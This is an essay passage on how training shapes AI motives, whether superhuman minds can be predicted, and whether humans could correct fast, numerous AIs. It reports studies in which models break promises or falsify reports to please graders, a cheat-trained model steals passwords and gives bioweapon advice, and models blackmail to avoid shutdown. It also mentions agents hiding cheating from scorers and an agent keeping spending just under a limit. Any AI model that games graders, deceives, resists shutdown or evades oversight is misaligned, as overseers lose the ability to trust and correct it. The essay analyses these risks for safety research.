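By the late snapshot, the model's honesty had come to depend on what it thought the grader wanted. When it believed that honesty would be rewarded, it kept its promise more often than the early snapshot did. In one run it recalled that leadership treated broken commitments as failures, but reasoned that its score would probably depend on the task's tests, and broke the promise. A second experiment, in which models could falsify reports to a regulator, produced the same pattern.

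The evidence for a rise over training comes from a single run and mostly from short coding tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (4 December 2026), vigji tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear, so this kind of training does not always produce it.

The shift towards the grader seems to grow when models learn to cheat. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks, which both had learned to pass by editing the tests. This training raised the average shift from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

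### Why such motives spread

Training works somewhat like natural selection, and researchers have begun to borrow the mathematics of selection to describe it. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 30% of its attempts at a set of tasks, and attempts with this trait succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 40% of the time. Out of 100 attempts, 18 succeed with the trait and 28 without it, so the trait appears in 39% of the successes. If training makes the next round of attempts resemble the successes, 39% of that round will have the trait. The share would reach 49% after a second round and 96% after ten.

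Biologists describe this with the Price equation. In its simplest form, the change in the average level of a trait z is

Δz = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where w is the success of each attempt, w̄ is the average success, and Cov(w, z) is the covariance, which measures how closely success and the trait go together. In the example it gives (0.18 − 0.46 × 0.30) / 0.46, or about 0.09, which is the rise from 30% to 39%.

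The equation does not require the trait to cause success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a simulation in which the reward depended only on the hidden quality of each action, while a separate trait tended to accompany either good or bad actions. The trait became more common when it accompanied good actions and rarer when it accompanied bad ones. It could not spread if no action showed it at the start.

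Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, proposes a general framework of this kind, Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the different pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. This is meant to help developers identify which pressure spreads a bad trait, so that they can try to remove that pressure.

Varied training may be one such pressure. A habit that helps with only one kind of task is reinforced only by that task, while working out what the grader will reward helps with almost every task. *Physics of RL* explores this in a simple mathematical model and proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it starts out very rare, as long as the training is varied enough. This is a problem for developers, because they usually correct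 a wrong lesson by adding variety. For example, moving the coin around would teach the game-playing agent to look for it. But an AI that correctly guesses what each new grader will reward will keep scoring well as the training becomes more varied.

Real training runs fit the evolutionary picture fairly well. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes predicting how a language model's behaviours would change from how common they were before reinforcement learning and how strongly the reward favoured them. An equation fitted to a single run predicted the gains in 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. A related equation, using measurements from before the first training step, predicted whether a particular misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different rewards. This helps Bostrom's side of the argument, because makers who can forecast which motives their training will strengthen have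 a chance to change the rewards first.

### From one habit to a whole character

Training on a narrow task can also change unrelated behaviour. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a 2025 experiment in which Owain Evans and colleagues trained a previously well-behaved model to write code full of security holes. In ordinary conversation, the model then advised a bored user to try expired medicines, suggested theft and violence as ways to make money, and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

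In a follow-up, some of the same researchers trained a model to call birds by their nineteenth-century names, and it began to express nineteenth-century opinions, such as that women belong in the home. The reason for an action also mattered, since a model could write insecure code for a user's cybersecurity class without becoming generally malicious.

These results suggest that a model trained on a behaviour also learns something like a picture of who would behave that way. Someone who secretly plants security holes is probably malicious, unlike a teacher who writes them for a class.

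The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes a more deliberate use of the same effect. Chloe Li and colleagues trained two identical models to prefer the same cheeses. Beforehand, one model had read documents that explained the preferences as pro-American, and the other had read documents that explained them as a concern for affordability. After the same training, the first model favoured pro-American positions on policy, and the second preferred accessible products in areas such as art and fashion.

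Li and colleagues then tried explaining good values to models before training them to follow those values. They tested the models in scenarios where an AI agent learns it will be shut down and could resort to blackmail or spying. The average rate of harmful behaviour fell from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, and from 68% to 5% in an older version. They did not test whether the improvement survives heavy reinforcement learning, which is where Højmark and colleagues found problems.

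But reinforcement learning can also spread good behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that OpenAI added a small amount of training in traits such as truthfulness and concern for human well-being to its usual process. The model improved on 44 of 53 tests. Training on health conversations alone also improved its results on tests of deception and cheating.

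Bad training does not always corrupt a model's whole character either. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, August 2026) describes a large Claude model that Anthropic deliberately trained on 80 sets of tasks it knew could be cheated on. In simulations, the resulting "Hacker-Opus" stole passwords and attacked outside companies to get an answer key, even after describing its targets as real. It gave advice on making biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. The version before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

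Hacker-Opus, however, appeared well behaved when there was no visible grader or reward for misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation or of a desire for reward beyond the current task. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the model may treat cheating a grader as acceptable in its setting, much as the other model treated insecure code in a security class, and so need not think of itself as a villain. If so, the bad behaviour stays within tasks that look graded. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent doing valuable work will often have tests to pass or a score to raise.

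### How human the models are

Much of this evidence counts against the idea that AI minds must be alien. Models learn first from human writing, and the characters they take on are recognisable human types. Even the model that praised Hitler behaved like a human villain and proposed nothing as strange as filling the universe with park benches.

There are also some signs that models resemble us internally. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes "probes", small programs that detect when a model's internal activity matches a human concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or cheating. Højmark and colleagues expect that any capable model will form concepts of its user, its developer and its grader, because these matter to its situation. They think the match with human concepts may improve as models grow, but warn that heavy reinforcement learning could make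 a model's concepts harder to express in ordinary text.

Shared concepts make it easier to explain values to a model, which may be why Li's method works, but they do not make the model share those values. For example, a model needs a good concept of cheating to cheat carefully. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes tasks that are easy to cheat on from those that are not, and that this distinction grew over training.

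Human motives aren't automatically safe, either. In the shutdown scenarios, models without Li's extra training often justified harmful acts by appealing to self-preservation. A program that its owners can copy and restart has no obvious reason to fear shutdown as a person fears death, so the models may well have picked up the attitude from human writing. If so, the trouble came from a human motive that does not suit a program's situation. Models with the extra training were more willing to accept that they would not last.

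### What counts as a serious mistake

If every motive that developers did not intend counts as a serious mistake, Bostrom's reply is true but not very reassuring, because current methods produce such mistakes in ordinary training. Qi and colleagues think Hacker-Opus plausibly shows what Anthropic's normal training could produce if the company did not work hard to prevent cheating.

A better defence of Bostrom is that makers can find and correct their mistakes. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports on the security company Gray Swan's new test of reward hacking. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time, while several other companies' models cheated at least 10% of the time. Gray Swan points out that even a low rate adds up, because agents get many chances to cheat each day.

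Developers are also trying to reward the way a model reaches its answer. The company Goodfire gave models mathematics puzzles and a file of answers they were not supposed to open. Ordinary training taught them to open it almost every time. Goodfire then used a probe to detect cheating in the models' internal activity and penalised it, which Booth reports sharply reduced the cheating. The company has so far tried this only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones.

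Low rates of cheating are progress, but ambiguous evidence about motives. A model that wants to please its grader will also behave honestly in a test if it realises the test rewards honesty. Qi and colleagues found it very hard to tell from normal evaluations that Hacker-Opus was misaligned, even though they had trained it and knew what to look for. Makers have considerable influence over a model's motives, as Bostrom expected, but they cannot yet reliably check which motives they have produced.

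### A population that learns from itself

In these experiments, people chose the training tasks and grading rules, and the models first learned mostly from human writing. In an AI civilisation, other AIs would write most of what a model read and judge much of its work. The experiments are therefore reasonable evidence about the motives a model might start with, but much weaker evidence about how those motives would change among other AIs.

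Models can pass on traits in ways a human reader would not notice. Bored Panda's *Scientists Taught AI To Love Owls, Then Discovered Something Disturbing* is a popular account of a study published in *Nature* in April 2026. Researchers told one model to love owls and had it generate number sequences, then trained a second model on the numbers. The second model became more likely to name owls as its favourite animal. Traits also passed through computer code and mathematical reasoning. The effect generally required the two models to have the same or closely matched starting points, so a population descended from one model would be more exposed to it than a mixed population.

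Selection can also favour different behaviour in a population than in an individual. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models a "lineage", meaning the running copies of one model or its successive versions. Suppose an assistant must either send a document or withhold it. People reward sending 70% of the time and withholding the rest, and the assistant can't tell which they want. To earn the most reward, a single copy should always send. But all the copies face the same case at once, and people discard those that choose wrongly, so a lineage that always sends would die out the first time people wanted the document withheld.

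If f is the share of copies that send and p is how often people reward sending, the lineage's long-run growth depends on

p · ln f + (1 − p) · ln(1 − f)

This is highest when f equals p. In every case, the most successful lineage would therefore send the document in 70% of its copies and withhold it in 30%, although no user had asked for this mixture.

In this model, human approval decides which copies survive. If other AIs decided instead, the same formula would favour whatever those AIs rewarded, and nothing in it would correct a drift away from what people want. A group of AIs can also adopt aims that nobody gave it. Hindustan Times reported that the OpenAI agents that coordinated through a makeshift message board spent days working on a way to hide their cheating from human scorers.

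Good motives might be just as durable. OpenAI found that training a model in beneficial traits made it harder to corrupt, both by hostile instructions and by later harmful training. If AIs with such traits graded one another, they might catch a bad motive before it spread. Testing this would require an experiment in which models wrote each other's training texts and graded each other's work for many generations, while researchers tracked what happened to the models' original values.

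## Whether the actions of such minds could be predicted

In his 1993 paper, Vinge called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". LessWrong calls this view the *event horizon thesis*, after the boundary around a black hole that light inside cannot escape. On this view, superintelligence would be unpredictable in a different way from earlier technologies, so skill at forecasting those technologies would not help.

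The idea grew out of a story that Vinge could not sell. His "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is about a chimpanzee with computer-amplified intelligence, and the important sequel would have been about the first amplified human. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his account of trying to write a similar story, which the magazine editor John Campbell rejected with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

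To work out what a superhuman character would think, an author would have to think it too. Authors can make a character look cleverer than the author is. A crime writer can choose the murderer before inventing the clues, and can spend a week on a reply that the detective makes at once. These techniques work for a character who is quick or well informed, but they can't supply an idea that the author is unable to have.

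A novelist has to decide what the character says and does in every scene. A forecaster can often manage with less, so it helps to separate three kinds of prediction:

- a particular action, such as the next move in a chess game;
- an outcome, such as who wins the game;
- a broad regularity that holds for many agents with different goals, such as the tendency of competing traders to buy up an obvious bargain.

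Vinge's trouble as a novelist was mainly with particular actions, and that is also where the case for unpredictability is strongest.

### Why nobody can foresee every move

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could always predict Deep Blue's moves, you could play at least as well by making them yourself. To build a better player than themselves, its programmers therefore had to give up being able to predict its moves unaided. Yampolskiy (2019), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, claims to prove more generally that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take to achieve its objectives.

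"Precisely and consistently" is a demanding standard. A keen amateur can guess many of a grandmaster's moves, because many positions have only one sensible move. The amateur might be right most of the time but miss the few moves that decide the game. In a very simple game such as noughts and crosses, prediction can even be complete, because a person who knows the best reply to every move plays as well as any superintelligence could.

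The argument also applies only to unaided prediction. A reader of Arbital's page pointed out that a person could work out Deep Blue's exact moves by following its program on paper. That would take far too long, but a second computer running the same program would be fast enough. The owners of an AI more intelligent than they are could likewise find out exactly what it will do by running a copy on the same input, provided they switch off the randomness that most language models use in choosing words. But this works only for inputs they have in advance, and an AI at work in the world keeps receiving new ones.

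Unpredictability doesn't prove superior intelligence. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that an AI less capable than a person could still surprise people if it searched among options that humans find hard to handle.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

Chess players have Elo ratings, which rise and fall with their results. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score is

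E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. For a gap of 400 points, E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, so the stronger player should score about 91 points in a hundred games. A gap of 200 points gives 76%, and a gap of 800 gives 99%. The weaker player can make this forecast without being able to foresee the moves.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, describes a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't tell whether the friend will turn left or right at the next junction, but he confidently expects to reach the airport, and would expect it from any other starting point too. One reader compared this to a thermostat, since you can predict that the room will stay at 20°C without knowing when the heating will come on. The driver and the thermostat both adjust their actions to the circumstances so that the result stays the same.

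Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment that Yudkowsky helped to start, calls this state of mind "Vingean uncertainty". As an agent becomes more capable, an observer becomes less sure of its exact actions but more sure of the outcome.

Arbital describes an opponent called RandomBlue to show how this differs from plain ignorance. In every position, you estimate how likely Deep Blue is to make each possible move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to your probabilities. If you know nothing about chess and there are 20 legal moves, you give each of them 5%. Your forecast of the next move is then the same for both opponents, but RandomBlue will lose to almost anyone, while Deep Blue will win. An odd move by Deep Blue also probably means that it found something you missed, whereas an odd move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

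To predict the outcome, you have to know the agent's goal and how its skill compares with the difficulty of the task or the skill of its opponents. In chess, you can get the goal from the rules and the relative skill from the players' ratings. Yudkowsky has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city well enough. If you are wrong about the goal, the forecast can fail completely. For example, a brilliant player who has secretly taken money to lose will probably lose. This seriously limits predictions about AIs, because their goals are so hard to check.

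Skill is also harder to establish for a new kind of mind. A rating summarises past games, so the 91% forecast depends on the players continuing to perform as they have before. A superhuman mind that took charge of an economy would have no record of running one.

Some processes are also impossible to predict, however skilled the forecaster. AI Impacts, a research group, explains that nobody can, even in principle, predict a pinball's path among the machine's disks for more than 12 bounces, because nobody can measure the ball's position more finely than the size of an atom. A player can still keep the ball in play by using the flippers to respond to each bounce. A superhuman mind might likewise steer a process it could not predict, but only if it could keep intervening.

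### What insects can predict about people

An observer can sometimes recognise an agent's methods without knowing its goal. Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine with superconducting cables. A human engineer could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the aliens want it for. Such inferences rely on broad regularities, such as the fact that a great many goals require energy.

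In a 1998 debate with colleagues about Vinge's singularity, Hal Finney argued that we might predict some simple aspects of superhuman behaviour while missing most of what lay behind it. He was responding to a comparison people often make, that a superhuman mind would be as far above us as we are above insects, so we could understand nothing about it. Finney replied that insects probably don't understand anything in our sense, so the fair question is whether their built-in model of the world works as well for humans as it does for other things. For the insects' purposes, it often does. A butterfly avoids people because it avoids all large animals, and this serves it well because some people try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived alongside people without any idea of what people are doing.

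The comparison is less comforting than Finney made it sound. The butterfly's instinct protects it from a person with a net but not from a farmer who ploughs up the meadow, which may be a much greater danger. The insects that do well among people are also the survivors of many generations of natural selection, which shaped their instincts mostly through death. Unlike insects, people can reason about situations that have never happened before. But Finney's argument shows only that people could make some successful predictions, and those may not be the ones they most need.

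Nick Bostrom objected to the strict claim that nothing can be known about the world after the singularity. If that were true, he argued, people would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because they could not tell what their present actions would lead to.

This is a problem for Vinge, who wanted people to establish good starting conditions. He conceded much of the point in his 1998 reply to commentators, writing that if the takeoff is soft, speculating about what superhumans might be like is "a matter of life and death". The problem doesn't refute strict unpredictability, which could be true even if it is unwelcome.

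Bostrom thought people could foresee several things:

- A superintelligence would spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.
- If many independent AIs competed with one another, economics would predict some of their behaviour.
- The world would probably settle into whatever state best satisfied the values of the people who built the first superintelligences, so a forecaster could start by listing the values those people were likely to hold.

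The economic prediction requires the least knowledge, because competition puts pressure on agents with very different goals. The prediction about space assumes that a superintelligence would want more matter and energy than it could get at home, which is plausible for many goals but not all. The prediction about values works only if the makers pass on the values they intend. Bostrom also admitted that someone who knew what a superintelligence valued might still not know what the world would look like. For example, they might know that it wanted to maximise pleasure but have no idea how it would arrange matter to do so.

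The firmest predictions come from physics and mathematics, and are mostly about what will not happen. Vinge recalled once suggesting that, after the singularity, any goal people could state and objectively measure might be attainable. He accepted that Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist in the exchange, had given good examples of clear goals that would remain out of reach. For example, as far as physicists know, no amount of intelligence would let anyone send a signal faster than light.

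### The prediction horizon

A prediction horizon is the point in the future beyond which people can't predict or understand much of what happens. Vinge said in 1998 that this was part of what he wanted "singularity" to convey. He took the metaphor from general relativity, where a singularity is where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description must replace it. After reading the replies, Hanson concluded that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", only "qualitatively less understandable".

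In *Re: The Singularity*, an email from July 1998, Robin Hanson asked whether forecasts of 2098 made in 1998 would be no better than those made in 1898. His correspondent said they would essentially be no better if a singularity came before 2098, because only the laws of physics would still limit what could happen. Hanson replied that one forecast can be more accurate than another without ruling anything out with certainty. In a later message, he added that prediction gets harder the further ahead you look, whatever date you start from. He thought it a much stronger claim that one special date blocks prediction beyond it.

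Both could be partly right if forecasts go out of date because of how much changes rather than how much time passes. Suppose a forecast stays useful for about ten years at today's rate of change. It would stay useful for one year if change became ten times faster, and for about five weeks if change became a hundred times faster. From far in advance, this might look like a single date beyond which nothing can be predicted, but people living through it could still predict a few weeks ahead.

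In the debate with Finney and colleagues, Mike Lorrey argued that the singularity is always in the future, because people see further as their intelligence grows. Vinge agreed that "horizon" was a better word than "singularity" for someone who became superhuman. But he expected a change as great as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, which would be too great for ordinary humans to adapt to. Max More quotes a comparison Vinge liked to use in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. If you brought Mark Twain forward to 1997, you could explain the modern world to him in a day or two, but a goldfish would remain "permanently clueless".

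Hanson thought that any creature with a human level of thought could understand higher levels in at least a general way, though perhaps slowly, so he rejected the comparison of people to goldfish. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view, only an intuition. He had also come to find a more moderate view plausible, in which the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's but would have extraordinarily good intuition. People might then understand its aims and decisions reasonably well without being able to reproduce the hunches behind them.

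### Hutter's outside observer

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, asks what people outside a singularity would see. He imagines machines turning a fixed amount of matter into ever more efficient computers, which house a society of software minds. At first, outsiders can record events and study them in slow motion, but they fall further and further behind. Later their recording equipment can't keep up, and they can measure only coarse statistical or physical properties. The insiders could send them information, but only as fast as a human brain can absorb it. Hutter doubts that the outsiders would still connect what they saw with intelligence, and suggests that it might look to them like a black hole watched from a safe distance.

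If AIs ran 50 times faster than humans, observers who played back every recording at human speed would need 50 years to follow one year of events. Something like Hutter's first stage has already happened on a small scale. OpenAI's agents sent 2.7 million messages about the Navier–Stokes problem, and a person who spent one minute on each would need more than 22 working years to read them.

A random sample of 1,000 messages from such a collection would show what share of them were about a common topic, to within about three percentage points. But if only 27 of the 2.7 million messages were about a secret plan, the sample would have about a 1% chance of including any of them. Observers who see only statistical patterns may therefore forecast a society's ordinary behaviour quite well but miss a rare event that changes its direction.

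Hutter supports his conclusion with an argument from information theory. Software minds would have good reasons to compress their data, such as saving memory. Compression removes regularities, so a file containing the letters AB a million times can shrink to an instruction to write AB a million times. Once no regularities remain, the result looks exactly like random noise, because any visible pattern would allow further compression. Hutter suggests that an increasingly intelligent society might therefore look increasingly like noise from the outside.

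He is right about compression, but his conclusion about the society doesn't follow. A compressed file looks like noise only to someone who doesn't know how to unpack it. For example, the contents of a ZIP file look close to random, but almost any computer can open one. An AI society might use methods that outsiders didn't know, but then outsiders would be unable to read the data because they lacked the method, not because the data was compressed. Perfect compression also can't be guaranteed, since mathematicians have proved that no program can find the shortest description of every file. A working society would also want some repetition in its messages so that recipients could correct errors.

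The greater weakness is that the argument applies to stored data and messages but not to their effects. A factory has to unpack a compressed order before its machines can carry it out. Outsiders who could not read the messages could still count new power stations and see what the factories made. A beginner might likewise find Deep Blue's moves as arbitrary as RandomBlue's, but could still see that only Deep Blue kept winning.

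In Hutter's second scenario, outsiders would clearly notice the software society, because it spreads outward and turns more and more matter into computers of fixed efficiency. They soon have to compete with it for resources, and he thinks they could probably only flee, until it expanded too fast for them to escape. His argument about noise is more convincing for a society that stays within a fixed amount of matter and wants nothing from people. Vinge also thought people might fail to recognise such an intelligence and mistake it for a force of nature.

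### Whether unpredictability means loss of control

People can control something without being able to predict it. OpenAI's mathematicians did not know the Navier–Stokes proof before their agents found it, but they did not have to trust the agents' work, because a computer could check it. A proof checker accepts an argument only if every step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules, however clever or well-meaning the author is. People still had to make sure that the agents had proved the right statement, but a statement is far shorter than its proof. A faulty proof also does no damage before it is checked.

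Limits on what an AI can affect have a similar benefit. A novice can't imagine everything a powerful chess program might do on the board but, as Arbital points out, does know that the program won't reach out and knock the board over.

Vinge's fast-thinking prisoner shows how guards can lose control of a mind when it does something they didn't foresee. They want its advice because it notices things they miss, but this also means they can't fully check the advice themselves. Suppose it recommends a new design for the computer network that holds it. The guards can test whether the network runs faster, but they don't know everything else the design might allow. If the design also lets the prisoner out, they may discover this only after it has left.

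The guards could have predicted the outcome, though. They could guess that the prisoner wanted to leave, and they knew how much more time it had to think. Like a chess player facing someone rated 800 points higher, they could be almost sure of losing without knowing how. That prediction would help them only if they could still refuse to engage with the prisoner. They could ignore everything it told them, but then they would get no benefit from its advice.

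## Whether humans could correct AIs that outpace and outnumber them

People may foresee trouble with an AI and still be unable to stop it. To correct an AI, they have to notice that something is going wrong, understand why, decide what to do and act, all before the damage becomes irreversible.

### Control as a loop

Many writers discuss losing control of AI without defining control. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goal must also be something that would not happen anyway, so nobody controls the sunrise. To stay in control, people need a continuous loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, because the world keeps changing.

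The four steps of noticing, understanding, deciding and acting are the same loop with sensing split into the first two, because people can have accurate data and still misread it. For example, a political party may have correct figures from an old poll but misjudge how people will vote after a scandal. Any step can fail by itself. A truck driver dazzled by the sun doesn't notice the car ahead, a drunk driver may see it but not decide to brake, and a driver whose brakes are broken decides in time but can't stop.

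By this definition, people can be in control without directing every detail. A delivery company controls whether parcels arrive on time without steering the trucks, because its drivers want to keep their jobs and earn their bonuses. Nobody could direct each of several million AIs, so human control would depend on whether people could still change the overall course.

The loop also has to be powerful enough. In 1956, W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer in the study of control systems, stated this as the law of requisite variety, which holds that a controller needs as many responses as there are disturbances. In the simplest case, no single response turns two different disturbances into the same outcome. D disturbances and R responses then leave at least D/R possible outcomes. Someone with 20 responses to 100 kinds of disturbance can't narrow the outcomes to fewer than five, which is not good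 enough if only one is acceptable.

Chin and colleagues apply the law to time as well as strength. A heating system may be powerful enough for any blizzard, but it won't keep a room warm if its thermostat takes one reading a year. They also distinguish what a system could do from what it will do. A government that could legally close a data centre but never would is like a heater set never to run at full power.

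Ashby's law is less discouraging than it sounds, because one response can deal with many disturbances. A thermostat turns the heating on whether the room is cold because of a blizzard or an open window. Switching off the computers would likewise end many kinds of AI misbehaviour, including some that nobody had thought of. But it would also end the AIs' useful work, so people with no other response would have to either put up with a problem or lose that work.

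If t is the time between the start of a harmful process and the point where people can no longer undo it, correction works only if

notice + understand + decide + act < t

where each word stands for the time that step takes. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, gives the example of an empire, which can't hold a distant province if the rebels can dig in and raise an army before troops arrive from the capital. One solution is to give local governors the power to respond.

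Faster thinking shortens only the part of t that consists of thinking. Suppose a harmful plan takes 100 hours of thought and 48 hours of waiting for events in the outside world. At a speed ratio of 50, people have 50 hours to stop it. At a ratio of a million, they still have 48. People's best protection against speed is therefore any slow step that the AIs can't skip. Some digital harms, such as leaking a file, have almost no slow steps.

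Large numbers of AIs don't shorten t, but they can produce more cases than people can handle. One estimate is that a single company could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. If each did something that needed investigating once in 10,000 working days, there would be 2,000 cases a day. If each case took a person two days, the company would need 4,000 investigators to keep up.

### The argument and its premises

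The argument that people could not correct such AIs combines speed, numbers and motives, and it also relies on a premise about access that writers often leave unstated:

1. AIs can finish a harmful course of action before people can notice, understand, decide and act.
2. There are too many AIs for people to check more than a small share of what they do.
3. AIs have some aims that people reject, and they keep pursuing those aims when people object.
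4. AIs can affect things that matter without waiting for a person or a slow physical process.
5. Therefore people can't correct the AIs in time.

To see which premises the conclusion needs, remove them one at a time.

Without premise 3, the AIs are fast and numerous but want what people want. They would still make mistakes, which could spread widely before anyone noticed. But they would report them, stop when asked and help with the repairs, so people could still change course unless a mistake was irreversible. This depends on the AIs being willing to accept correction, which is different from sharing people's present goals. An AI devoted to curing a disease might resist if people later decided to spend the money on something else.

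If the AIs are hostile and numerous but no faster than people, premise 1 fails. People could then hold meetings, pass laws and call the police, as they do with hostile human organisations. They might still lose, since 20 million determined opponents would be about ten times the size of the world's largest army. They might also miss a slow change because no single step looked alarming. But they would usually get more than one chance to respond.

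A few hostile, fast AIs would be easier to watch than millions, and people would probably know which computers to switch off. But a program that can reach more hardware can copy itself, so a few might soon become many. Sandberg mentions "Warhol worms", a proposed type of worm that could spread across the internet in about fifteen minutes. Even a single AI could do lasting damage if it had access to something important, as Vinge's prisoner would after its escape.

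Finally, suppose premise 4 is false and every important action requires a human decision. Even if the AIs were fast, numerous and hostile, people could refuse to carry out their plans. This protection would fail if people approved requests without understanding them, or if the AIs found a way around the approval step.

The argument therefore depends most on access. Speed, numbers and hostile aims each make correction harder, but people could lose some control without any one of them. Hostile aims make the loss more likely to last, because the AIs would resist repairs. Chin and colleagues likewise argue that disruption is enough for people to lose control, even if no AI gains it, and that AIs far below superintelligence can cause such disruption.

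### Crashes too fast for people

Automated trading is a well-documented case of machines that were fast, numerous and not designed to cause harm. On 6 May 2010, an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Drum (2010) puts their value at $4 billion. Daly, in *The Telltale Trade*, calls the program a "fire-and-forget algorithm" and notes that it ignored price.

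The program started at 2:32 p.m. and sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Over the same period, investors making long-term changes to their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts and bought only about 50,000. Other traders had to absorb the rest, and buyers became scarce. The trouble then spread to ordinary shares, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). In what became known as the Flash Crash, the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing about $1 trillion, before recovering much of the loss.

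At 2:45:28, an automatic mechanism at the exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, then began to rise. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The original program kept selling until 2:51, even as prices rose.

The exchange could halt trading within seconds because people had decided in advance when it should stop. They took far longer to understand what had happened. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, a list of official reports from the American regulator for futures trading, dates the preliminary findings to 18 May and the full explanation to 30 September, nearly five months later. An advisory committee's recommendations came out the following February, more than nine months after the halt.

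The exchange could therefore correct a problem that nobody yet understood. This worked partly because a pause helps in many kinds of panic, and partly because traders wanted to buy once prices had fallen far enough. The pause gave them a chance to do so, but it would have done little good if they had wanted the market to collapse. However, the advisory committee thought five seconds might be too short if major news broke, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

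Much smaller crashes happen too fast for any person to respond. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues concluded that people "lose the ability to intervene in real time" at such speeds. An earlier version, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), reports 18,520 sudden price movements between 2006 and 2011. In each, a share price moved in one direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds. A chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and in many activities a person needs at least a second to notice something and react.

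Johnson and colleagues also found that events lasting less than about a second followed a different statistical pattern from longer ones. They argue that very fast programs have to be simple, so they have few strategies to choose from. In their model, a program that looks at the last m price movements chooses among 2^(m+1) distinct strategies. If m is 3, a thousand programs would share 16 strategies, an average of more than 60 programs per strategy. Many would then buy or sell together without coordinating. In a crowded market like this, a hundredfold increase in the number of programs would make price swings a hundred times larger, compared with ten times larger in a market with many different strategies.

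Later evidence supports a simpler cause for many of these events. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, studied 100 heavily traded American shares in each of two years and found 526 such events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, of which 492 happened on one unusual day in January. They think traders often cancel orders and leave a gap, so the next large order makes the price jump. People or machines could start this. If this explanation is right, the events are weak evidence for a special kind of machine behaviour, but people would still be too slow to intervene during one.

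After the Flash Crash, American exchanges tested industry-wide circuit breakers. The first version paused trading in a stock for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% within five minutes. Sandberg describes circuit breakers as a form of government that works at machine speed, but he warns that they may let through any event their designers have not described. A 0.8% price movement, for example, would not trigger a 10% limit.

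A circuit breaker also can't detect whether the programs have misinterpreted the news. Sandberg recalls that oil prices jumped in 2013 after the Israeli military posted a message about the Yom Kippur War, fought 40 years earlier. Double-checking the news takes too long in a market where trading quickly is profitable. Once prices are moving, even a trader who knows the truth may do better by following the others.

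### Why AIs that plan are harder to stop

The trading cases suggest that an automatic halt can work at machine speed, before anyone knows what has gone wrong. They also suggest that many similar programs can cause harm together even if none of them was designed to. Both lessons probably apply to more capable AIs.

However, the program that sold the E-Mini contracts did not anticipate the pause or try to avoid it. An AI that plans might do both. Suppose a company automatically stops any agent that spends more than $10,000 in an hour. A faulty program that spends as fast as it can will soon trigger the limit, but an agent that plans around the limit could spend $9,900 an hour, or $237,600 a day, without being stopped. The company could add a daily limit, but the agent could then look for another gap in the rules. In Ashby's terms, the agent could choose disturbances that the controller can't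 counter.

Exchanges also have the advantage that every E-Mini trade goes through one company's computers, and a price is a single number that a machine can easily check. There is no equally simple measure of whether a million agents are taking a research programme in a bad direction. Exchanges can cancel some mistaken trades afterwards, but nobody can undo the publication of a dangerous design.

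In some ways, AIs that plan could be easier to correct. Unlike a trading program, a capable agent can explain itself and follow new instructions that its code doesn't cover, if it is willing to.

### How much a fast halt can do

A company that runs AIs could halt their work the way an exchange halts trading. Suppose it can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so.

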